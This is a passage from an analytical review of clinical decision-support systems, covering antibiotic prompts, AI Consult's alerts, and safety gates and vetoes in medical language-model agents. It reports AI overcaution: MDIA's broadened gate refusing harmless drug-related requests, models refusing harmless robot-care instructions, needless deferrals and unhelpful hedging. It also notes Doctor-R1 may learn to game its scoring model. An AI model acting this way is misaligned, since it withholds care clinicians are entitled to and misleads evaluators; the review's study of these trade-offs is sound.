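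The safety results were less clear for abdominal infections than for pneumonia. Length of stay was no worse with the prompts, within the margin the researchers had set, but they called the result for transfers to intensive care "indeterminate". The estimated transfer rate was 10% higher with the prompts, with a 90% confidence interval from 1% lower to 23% higher. The paper still concludes that the prompts reduced broad antibiotic use without increasing transfers, which is more than this result can support.

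### The few patients who need broad treatment

Critics of narrower treatment worry about the few patients who have a resistant organism, especially those with sepsis. The first antibiotic may not work for these patients, and the laboratory may take days to detect the resistance.

These patients are too few to have much effect on the average results of the INSPIRE trials. After allowing for the small change in the comparison hospitals, the pneumonia prompts kept about 105 of every 1,000 patients off broad antibiotics. If 2% of those 105 had an organism that needed a broad antibiotic, about two in every 1,000 patients started on the wrong drug. Even if both went to intensive care as a result, the transfer rate would rise only from about 69 to 71 per 1,000. The trial could not have detected a rise that small, because its confidence interval for the transfer rate ran from 11% lower to 21% higher.

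The prompts could be worthwhile because, on the same figures, about 103 patients avoided an unnecessary broad antibiotic for every two who started on the wrong drug. The policy would do net harm only if starting a patient on the wrong drug were more than about 50 times as bad as giving an unnecessary broad one. That is plausible for a patient close to septic shock, but much less so for a stable patient whose doctor can change the drug when the results arrive.

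The main analysis in these trials also excluded anyone who moved to intensive care within two days of admission, which could include patients who deteriorated quickly because their first antibiotic had failed. Gohil and colleagues repeated the pneumonia analysis with patients who moved after the first day included and got nearly identical results, but this still left out those who deteriorated on the first day. Death was not one of the main safety outcomes, but when the researchers counted each death as a transfer to intensive care, the results again barely changed.

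One safety measure that did differ was how often doctors switched patients with pneumonia to a broad antibiotic after starting them on a narrower one. This rate was 18% lower in the hospitals with prompts. Perhaps fewer of these patients needed to switch, because the prompts had led doctors to start more low-risk patients on narrower antibiotics. Doctors may also have waited too long to broaden treatment for some patients, and the trial cannot rule this out.

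Patients with cancer are a harder test because many have weakened immunity. *Improving Empiric Antibiotic Selection for Patients With Cancer Hospitalized With Infection* (Gohil, Avery and colleagues, 2026) examined 36,861 such patients from the four trials. Broad antibiotic use fell by 17% to 27%, depending on the infection. Across the four trials combined, 4.6% of patients in the hospitals with prompts died in hospital during the intervention period, compared with 4.4% in the others. The two groups' death rates had also been within 0.2 percentage points of each other before the prompts began, so there is no clear sign of harm.

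The margin of safety was narrower for urinary infections than for pneumonia. Among cancer patients with pneumonia whom the software rated as low risk, fewer than 1.4% had MRSA and fewer than 1.9% had *Pseudomonas*. For urinary infections, up to 9% of the low-risk patients had bacteria resistant to several common antibiotics. That is still below the 10% limit, but as many as one in 11 of these patients could have started on a drug that did not work. The true figure may be lower, because a urine sample can contain bacteria that are not causing the illness.

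The evidence is weakest for patients with severe neutropenia, who have very few of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. During the intervention period, 27 of 425 such patients died in the hospitals with prompts and 37 of 462 in the others. These numbers are too small to rule out an increase in mortality of one or two percentage points. The software's risk models were not designed for people with weakened immunity, and national guidance recommends covering *Pseudomonas* when a patient with neutropenia has a fever. INSPIRE relied on doctors to decline the prompt in such cases, but it would be safer for the software not to show it.

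The main danger is to patients who turn out to need a broad antibiotic, so comparing deaths among only those patients would be far more likely to reveal harm than averaging over all 44,780 patients treated during the pneumonia trial's intervention period. In that period, the laboratory found organisms that required a broad antibiotic in 657 patients in the hospitals with prompts and 740 in the others. These two groups should be comparable, because the prompts are unlikely to have affected who had these organisms and doctors took samples about equally often in both sets of hospitals.

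## AI Consult and other language-model systems: warnings, blocks and qualified advice

INSPIRE's prompts addressed only whether a patient needed a broad antibiotic. A language model can give feedback on almost any part of a consultation, because it works from the clinician's notes and needs no separate rule for each problem. It can therefore catch mistakes that nobody thought to write a rule for, but it is harder to predict when it will flag a problem.

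AI Consult is an adviser of this kind, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, developed it for clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a year of supervised practice. Penda had already tried decision trees. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* that adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90% within a year of Penda introducing the trees, but their rules covered only some common conditions.

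### Green, yellow and red

In the first version of AI Consult, clinicians had to click a button to get advice. They used it in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The version Penda tested in 2025 ran automatically whenever a clinician finished typing the patient's complaint, the notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines. The model received the record and a summary of local guidelines, and returned a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

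| Response | Meaning | What the clinician had to do | Visits with a treatment error when this was the final response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | Nothing | 33.6% |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | Nothing, but could open the message | 54.0% |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | Read and acknowledge a pop-up before continuing | 68.1% |

A red response was a soft stop, because the clinician could acknowledge it and leave the plan unchanged. Physicians estimated the error rates by reviewing a sample of visits. The colours were informative about treatment, but a third of green visits still had an error. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% for each colour, so the colours were no guide.

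If a good order did as much good as a bad one did harm, blocking would be justified when more than half of the blocked orders were bad, and red responses would meet that threshold. But many of the errors were omissions, such as a missing follow-up plan or advice to the patient. Blocking the prescription would withhold the drug without supplying what was missing.

Penda had to adjust the threshold for red alerts by trial and error. Early versions flagged incomplete histories so often that clinicians could not have avoided the alerts without changing how the clinics worked, so Penda relaxed that standard. It kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate. Some inappropriate alerts remained; one clinician complained of getting red alerts for injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down.

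### Fewer errors, but no clear benefit to patients

Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. In all, 57 clinicians had access and 49 worked without it. The study ran from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, but their two groups (20,589 with AI Consult and 18,990 without) add up to 39,579.

A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main period, from March onwards, they found 16.0% fewer diagnostic errors in the AI Consult group (95% confidence interval 6.9% to 24.2%) and 12.7% fewer treatment errors (6.8% to 18.3%). These relative reductions imply that about 29% of visits in the AI Consult group had a diagnostic error, compared with about 35% in the group without it, and about 49% had a treatment error, compared with about 57%.

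The improvement in care may be smaller than measured. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, and the physicians judged visits only from the notes, so some visits may have looked better because the clinician had recorded more. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only fair. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

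AI Consult had little effect until Penda persuaded clinicians to act on it. In the first month, treatment errors were only 4.3% lower with the software, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then appointed enthusiasts in each clinic, coached clinicians individually and told them how often they left red responses unresolved compared with their colleagues. In the AI Consult group, the share of visits that ended with an unresolved red response fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed at about 40% in the other group, where the software ran in the background without showing its responses. Clinicians with AI Consult also began to trigger fewer red responses, which suggests that they were learning from it.

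The median consultation lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without. If consultation length were the only limit, a clinician would see 3.7 patients an hour instead of 4.6. In a busy clinic, the extra checking makes some patients wait longer.

About a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant, and Penda reached only about four in ten patients.

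Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heart rate died after seeing a clinician without access to AI Consult. The software, running hidden from the clinician, had produced several red responses recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs. An infant with low oxygen died in the group with access, after red responses that recommended oxygen. This was early in the study, when alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the advice itself caused harm.

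A later randomised trial, published in 2026, followed more than 9,600 patients at 16 clinics. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with AI Consult and 2.0% without, not a significant difference. Rates of hospitalisation and death were also similar. Experienced clinicians who did not know which visits had used the software judged the notes and treatment plans better with it.

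WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports 23% fewer treatment failures, also not a significant difference. The raw percentages show slightly more failures, so the 23% figure may come from a statistical adjustment. Neither result is good evidence of a benefit or a harm. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior authors, told NPR, the US broadcaster that produced the report, that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference because treatment rarely fails in primary care.

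In one safety report from Penda's own study, a clinician prescribed a drug that is contraindicated in the first three months of pregnancy, and AI Consult did not suggest a safer alternative. A conventional prescribing rule could have caught this if the record showed the pregnancy. Developers of other medical systems have added checks for such cases to their language models.

### MDIA: a gate that fired too often

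TietAI developed MDIA, a set of linked language-model agents that answer clinicians' questions. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) tested it on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases drawn from real conversations between clinicians and a chatbot. Another language model marks each answer against a list of criteria.

Before MDIA writes something that a patient or colleague might act on, such as a discharge leaflet, a safety gate compares the drugs with the patient's condition. For example, a clinician might ask for a translation of a leaflet that recommends loperamide for a patient with diarrhoea and a fever. Loperamide slows the gut and is contraindicated when an infection is causing the diarrhoea. The gate can block the request or, if that would be too strong, add a warning to the translated leaflet. The gate's short list of dangerous combinations includes isotretinoin in pregnancy.

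When the developers extended the gate to every kind of task, MDIA's score fell by 13.8 percentage points on a 50-case test. It had begun to refuse harmless requests that mentioned a drug, including requests for educational material and help answering misinformation. The developers then limited the gate to prescriptions, leaflets, clinical notes and similar documents. *Aletheia*'s screening program avoided this mistake by looking for a request as well as a hazard.

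In its narrow form, the gate raised the score by 2.2 points across all 525 cases and by 5.0 points across those where the user was trying to provoke a bad answer.

These figures are imprecise. A score on 50 cases has a standard error of about seven points. Cruz and Rey-Blanco report that a change to MDIA's answer format seemed to add 3.4 points on 50 cases but lowered the score by 2.5 points on the full set. The broad gate was probably a mistake, because the score fell by 13.8 points, though the true drop could be much smaller. The gain of 2.2 points is only about one standard error for that comparison, so it could easily be due to chance. An average score is also a poor measure of a safety gate, because preventing one fatal error in 525 answers would barely change it.

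### TumorBoard: release, qualify, defer or block

TumorBoard gives advice on brain tumours, where the right treatment depends on scans, tissue samples, genetic tests and what the patient has already received. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TumorBoard*, describe a separate agent for each kind of evidence. The agents enter their claims in a shared ledger with links to the evidence, and a critic looks for contradictions, missing facts and outdated guidelines. A "safety governor" then puts each recommendation into one of four states:

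- **Supported:** the evidence is sufficient, and the system releases the recommendation.
- **Qualified:** some lower-risk uncertainty remains, and the system releases the recommendation with that uncertainty attached.
- **Deferred:** the system holds the recommendation back, for example because a necessary test result is missing.
- **Blocked:** a high-risk recommendation has failed a safety rule.

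A chair agent writes the final note but cannot override a block. It can refer the case to a doctor and give the reason. Like MYCIN's vetoes, the block therefore restricts the software but not the doctor.

The standard also rises with the risk. A summary of the patient's history only has to follow from the evidence. A treatment recommendation must also have support from a current guideline, meet all its preconditions and come with a plan for monitoring the patient.

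In a test on 360 cases, adding the governor cut the rate of harmful recommendations from 11.7% to 3.9% but raised the rate of needless deferrals by 4.3 percentage points. If both rates apply to all cases, the governor prevents 78 harmful recommendations and causes 43 needless deferrals per 1,000 cases. It does more good than harm unless a needless deferral is more than 1.8 times as bad as a harmful recommendation.

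However, Liu and colleagues also tested a "typed council", which they describe as the same system without the governor, and only 6.8% of its recommendations were harmful. Compared with the typed council, the governor prevents 29 harmful recommendations for the same 43 deferrals, so it is worthwhile only if a deferral is less than about two-thirds as bad as a harmful recommendation. A few days' wait for a missing genetic test would usually meet that condition, but a delay to urgent surgery might not. Liu and colleagues do not explain why the two versions without a governor differ so much.

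Liu and colleagues also removed a decisive fact from some cases to test whether the system would detect the gap. It deferred 84.2% of these cases and made harmful recommendations in 5.8%. This is encouraging, because a language model can easily fill such a gap with a plausible guess. But the cases came from public data and invented patients, and the paper reports no ratings from the experts who were meant to judge the advice. Hospital evidence is often missing for months or contradictory in ways a test designer would not anticipate, so the governor might defer far more often there.

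### Doctor-R1: a veto during training

Doctor-R1 is a small language model that questions patients and suggests a diagnosis. Lai, Liu and colleagues (*Doctor-R1*, 2025) trained it by reinforcement learning, which gives a model numerical rewards for good performance as it practises a task. It practised on simulated patients, and a second model scored each of its replies from −5 to 5 on eight qualities, including safety, accuracy, completeness and empathy.

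Normally the reward is a weighted average of the eight scores, scaled to run from −1 to 1. Safety, reasoning and accuracy each have a weight of 1, and the other five weights add up to 3.2. Suppose a reply scores −2 for safety and 4 for everything else. The weighted average would be

(−2 × 1 + 4 × 5.2) / (5 × 6.2) = 0.61.

The model would thus receive a good reward for an unsafe reply, because high scores for kindness and thoroughness would offset the low safety score. The veto prevents this by setting the reward to −1 whenever the safety score is below zero, whatever the other scores are. If the reasoning or accuracy score is below zero, the reward is −0.75.

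This veto shapes the model's behaviour during training but does not check its answers once doctors or patients are using it. In a test, 0.8% of the model's replies were unsafe when it was trained with the veto, compared with 1.8% without it. On 500 cases, that is about four unsafe replies compared with nine, a difference that could be due to chance. The same model set the training rewards and scored safety in the test, so Doctor-R1 may have learned to give answers that this model scores highly. The scoring model's rankings agreed only weakly with those of two physicians.

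A training penalty of this kind could also teach a model to avoid the penalty by giving little advice. Lai and colleagues partly guard against that by rewarding complete answers and useful questions. Even so, four unsafe replies remained, and a hospital would still need to check finished answers to stop such replies.

### Harm from what a system leaves out

Safety gates screen for dangerous advice, but a system can also harm a patient by omitting something they need. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) describes a test built on 100 cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice, along with 1,000 altered versions of those cases. A panel of 29 physicians made 12,747 judgements about whether particular actions would help or harm the patient.

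*No-Harm-Jury A Jury-Based Multi-Dimensional Harm Evaluation Framework for Medical AI Responses* (2026) summarises the results for 20 language models and four medical search tools. Their advice had the potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and errors of omission made up more than 80% of the severe errors. A veto that removed every harmful recommendation and nothing else would have left those omissions in place, and an imperfect veto could have added to them by removing advice that the patient needed.

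The share of omissions may overstate the danger in practice. No patient was treated on this advice, and a doctor might order an obvious test that the model left out. A wrong instruction is arguably more dangerous than a missing one for a doctor who tends to follow the software. But a doctor who writes to a specialist is usually unsure what to do, and is less likely to supply what is missing without help.

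A case in the Doctor-R1 paper shows how an omission can happen. A simulated patient said only that he had been coughing for four days, but he had also coughed up about half a litre of blood, which is an emergency. GPT-4.1 asked about fever, breathlessness, asthma and weight, and never found out about the blood. Nothing it said was dangerous in itself, so a gate that screened its sentences for harmful advice would have let them all through. Lai and colleagues chose this example to show their own model at its best, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur.

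Warnings can deal with omissions better than vetoes can. AI Consult reduced errors most in history-taking, where they fell by 32%. In the NPR report on WEMU's site, Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, described a four-month-old boy with what seemed to be a cold. A yellow response flagged his high heart rate and included an instruction to check his heart. She heard a whooshing sound, and a specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

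### How often models refuse

Outright refusal is the most obvious kind of omission, and it is rare for ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) tested four models on open-ended questions in nine languages. GPT-4o had the highest refusal rate, at 0.44%, and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. But an average over all users can hide a problem that mostly affects a few groups. GPT-4o refused 1.5% of questions in Swahili and 2% in Zulu, and these two languages account for about 14 of its 16 refusals.

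Models refuse more often when they control something. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models instructions for a robot that helps care for patients. On average, the models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%.

Across the 72 models, the rate of refusing harmless instructions had almost no correlation with the rate of rejecting dangerous ones. Several of the safest models also rarely refused harmless instructions. Making a model more reluctant in general is therefore a poor substitute for teaching it which requests are dangerous.

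HealMed counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained no useful information. Its refusal figures would therefore not include a long answer that leaves out the dose or tells a doctor to consult a doctor.

### The case for a firm, independent block

A low refusal rate is desirable only if the answers are sound. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) examined how models respond to medical questions that come with false evidence. The evidence often misled the models, and they did not refuse even potentially hazardous questions. Another model checked 1,600 of the answers for refusals and found none. *No-Harm-Jury* also cites a study by Draelos and colleagues in which four models gave unsafe answers to between 5% and 13% of 222 questions from patients.

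When a language model gives a fluent wrong answer, the reader has little sign that it is wrong. Asking the same model whether it is sure may not help, because it may repeat the mistake for the same reason. A short list of absolute contraindications can block a dangerous prescription however persuasive the answer is. For example, if the record shows that a patient is pregnant, a rule can block isotretinoin regardless of the evidence the model was given.

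A check gives more protection when it is more independent of the system it checks. TumorBoard's governor acts on claims that language-model agents extract from the record, so if an agent misreads a pathology report, the governor may approve a treatment for the wrong tumour. ELEKTRA's two channels could fail together in a similar way. A guardian agent that challenges the adviser's output has the same weakness if both run on the same model. A conventional program that reads allergies, pregnancy and test results directly from the record would be more independent, although it would still miss anything nobody had entered.

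Finding a possible problem is easier than knowing what to do about it, which is a reason to let such a program raise many concerns quietly and block very few actions. Cruz and Rey-Blanco cite a 2025 evaluation in the British National Health Service in which a language model detected every case with a medication problem but fully resolved only 46.9% of the cases. It failed mostly by applying guidelines rigidly without regard to the patient.

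### A hedged answer is not a hedged plan

Developers often make a model safer by having it express more doubt, but this can make its advice less useful. MDIA's developers gave a more powerful model to the agent that checks the system's final answers. The system did not improve, because the new model hedged where the marking criteria called for a clear recommendation. Cruz and Rey-Blanco do not report how large the effect was. Criteria written for a test may also reward more certainty than a careful doctor would want.

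HealthBench, the broader test that preceded HealthBench Professional, treats hedging as a separate theme. Lai and colleagues reported that GPT-5 scored highest of the models tested on those cases, with 40 out of 100, compared with 46 overall. A model can score low by expressing too much doubt or too little, so the results show that models handle uncertainty poorly but not which of the two errors they make.

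A hedged answer describes uncertainty, whereas a hedged plan tells the doctor what to do about it. Suppose a patient's brain scan looks worse a few weeks after radiotherapy. The tumour may be growing, or the treatment may have caused swelling that will settle. A hedged answer would say that both are possible and that the doctor should consider the whole clinical picture, which the doctor already knew. A hedged plan might continue the present treatment, repeat the scan on a set date, and list the symptoms that should bring the patient back sooner. It would also state which result would justify changing treatment.

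The two can be worded equally cautiously. A simple test is whether the advice would change what the doctor does. "Aortic dissection cannot be excluded" leaves an emergency doctor with the same choice as before, whereas "Withhold blood thinners and scan within the hour" tells the doctor what to do. A statement of doubt is much more useful with a probability, because a doctor can compare a 10% chance of dissection with the threshold for scanning first.

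TumorBoard's "qualified" state could name the missing fact and what to do in the meantime, so that the patient still gets care while the doctor finds out more. It could also just add a sentence about uncertainty, which readers will probably learn to skip, as they do with routine alerts.

In the United States, regulation has also affected whether software gives one recommendation or several. Some decision support software for health professionals falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, provided among other things that the professional can review the basis for the advice. The Food and Drug Administration's 2022 guidance generally reserved this exemption for software that offered a list of options rather than a single specific recommendation. Under its revised guidance of January 2026, the agency does not intend to enforce the device requirements against software that gives a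 single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

The earlier approach gave developers a reason to pad the list. For a patient with a severe allergic reaction, adrenaline is the right first treatment, and adding weaker alternatives would not protect anyone. When several treatments are reasonable, a list lets the doctor choose, but it is not a hedged plan. MYCIN's recommendation of ampicillin with gentamicin was a single plan that covered four possible infections. If the two drugs had been listed as alternatives, a doctor who picked one could have left the patient untreated for the infection that the other was meant to cover.
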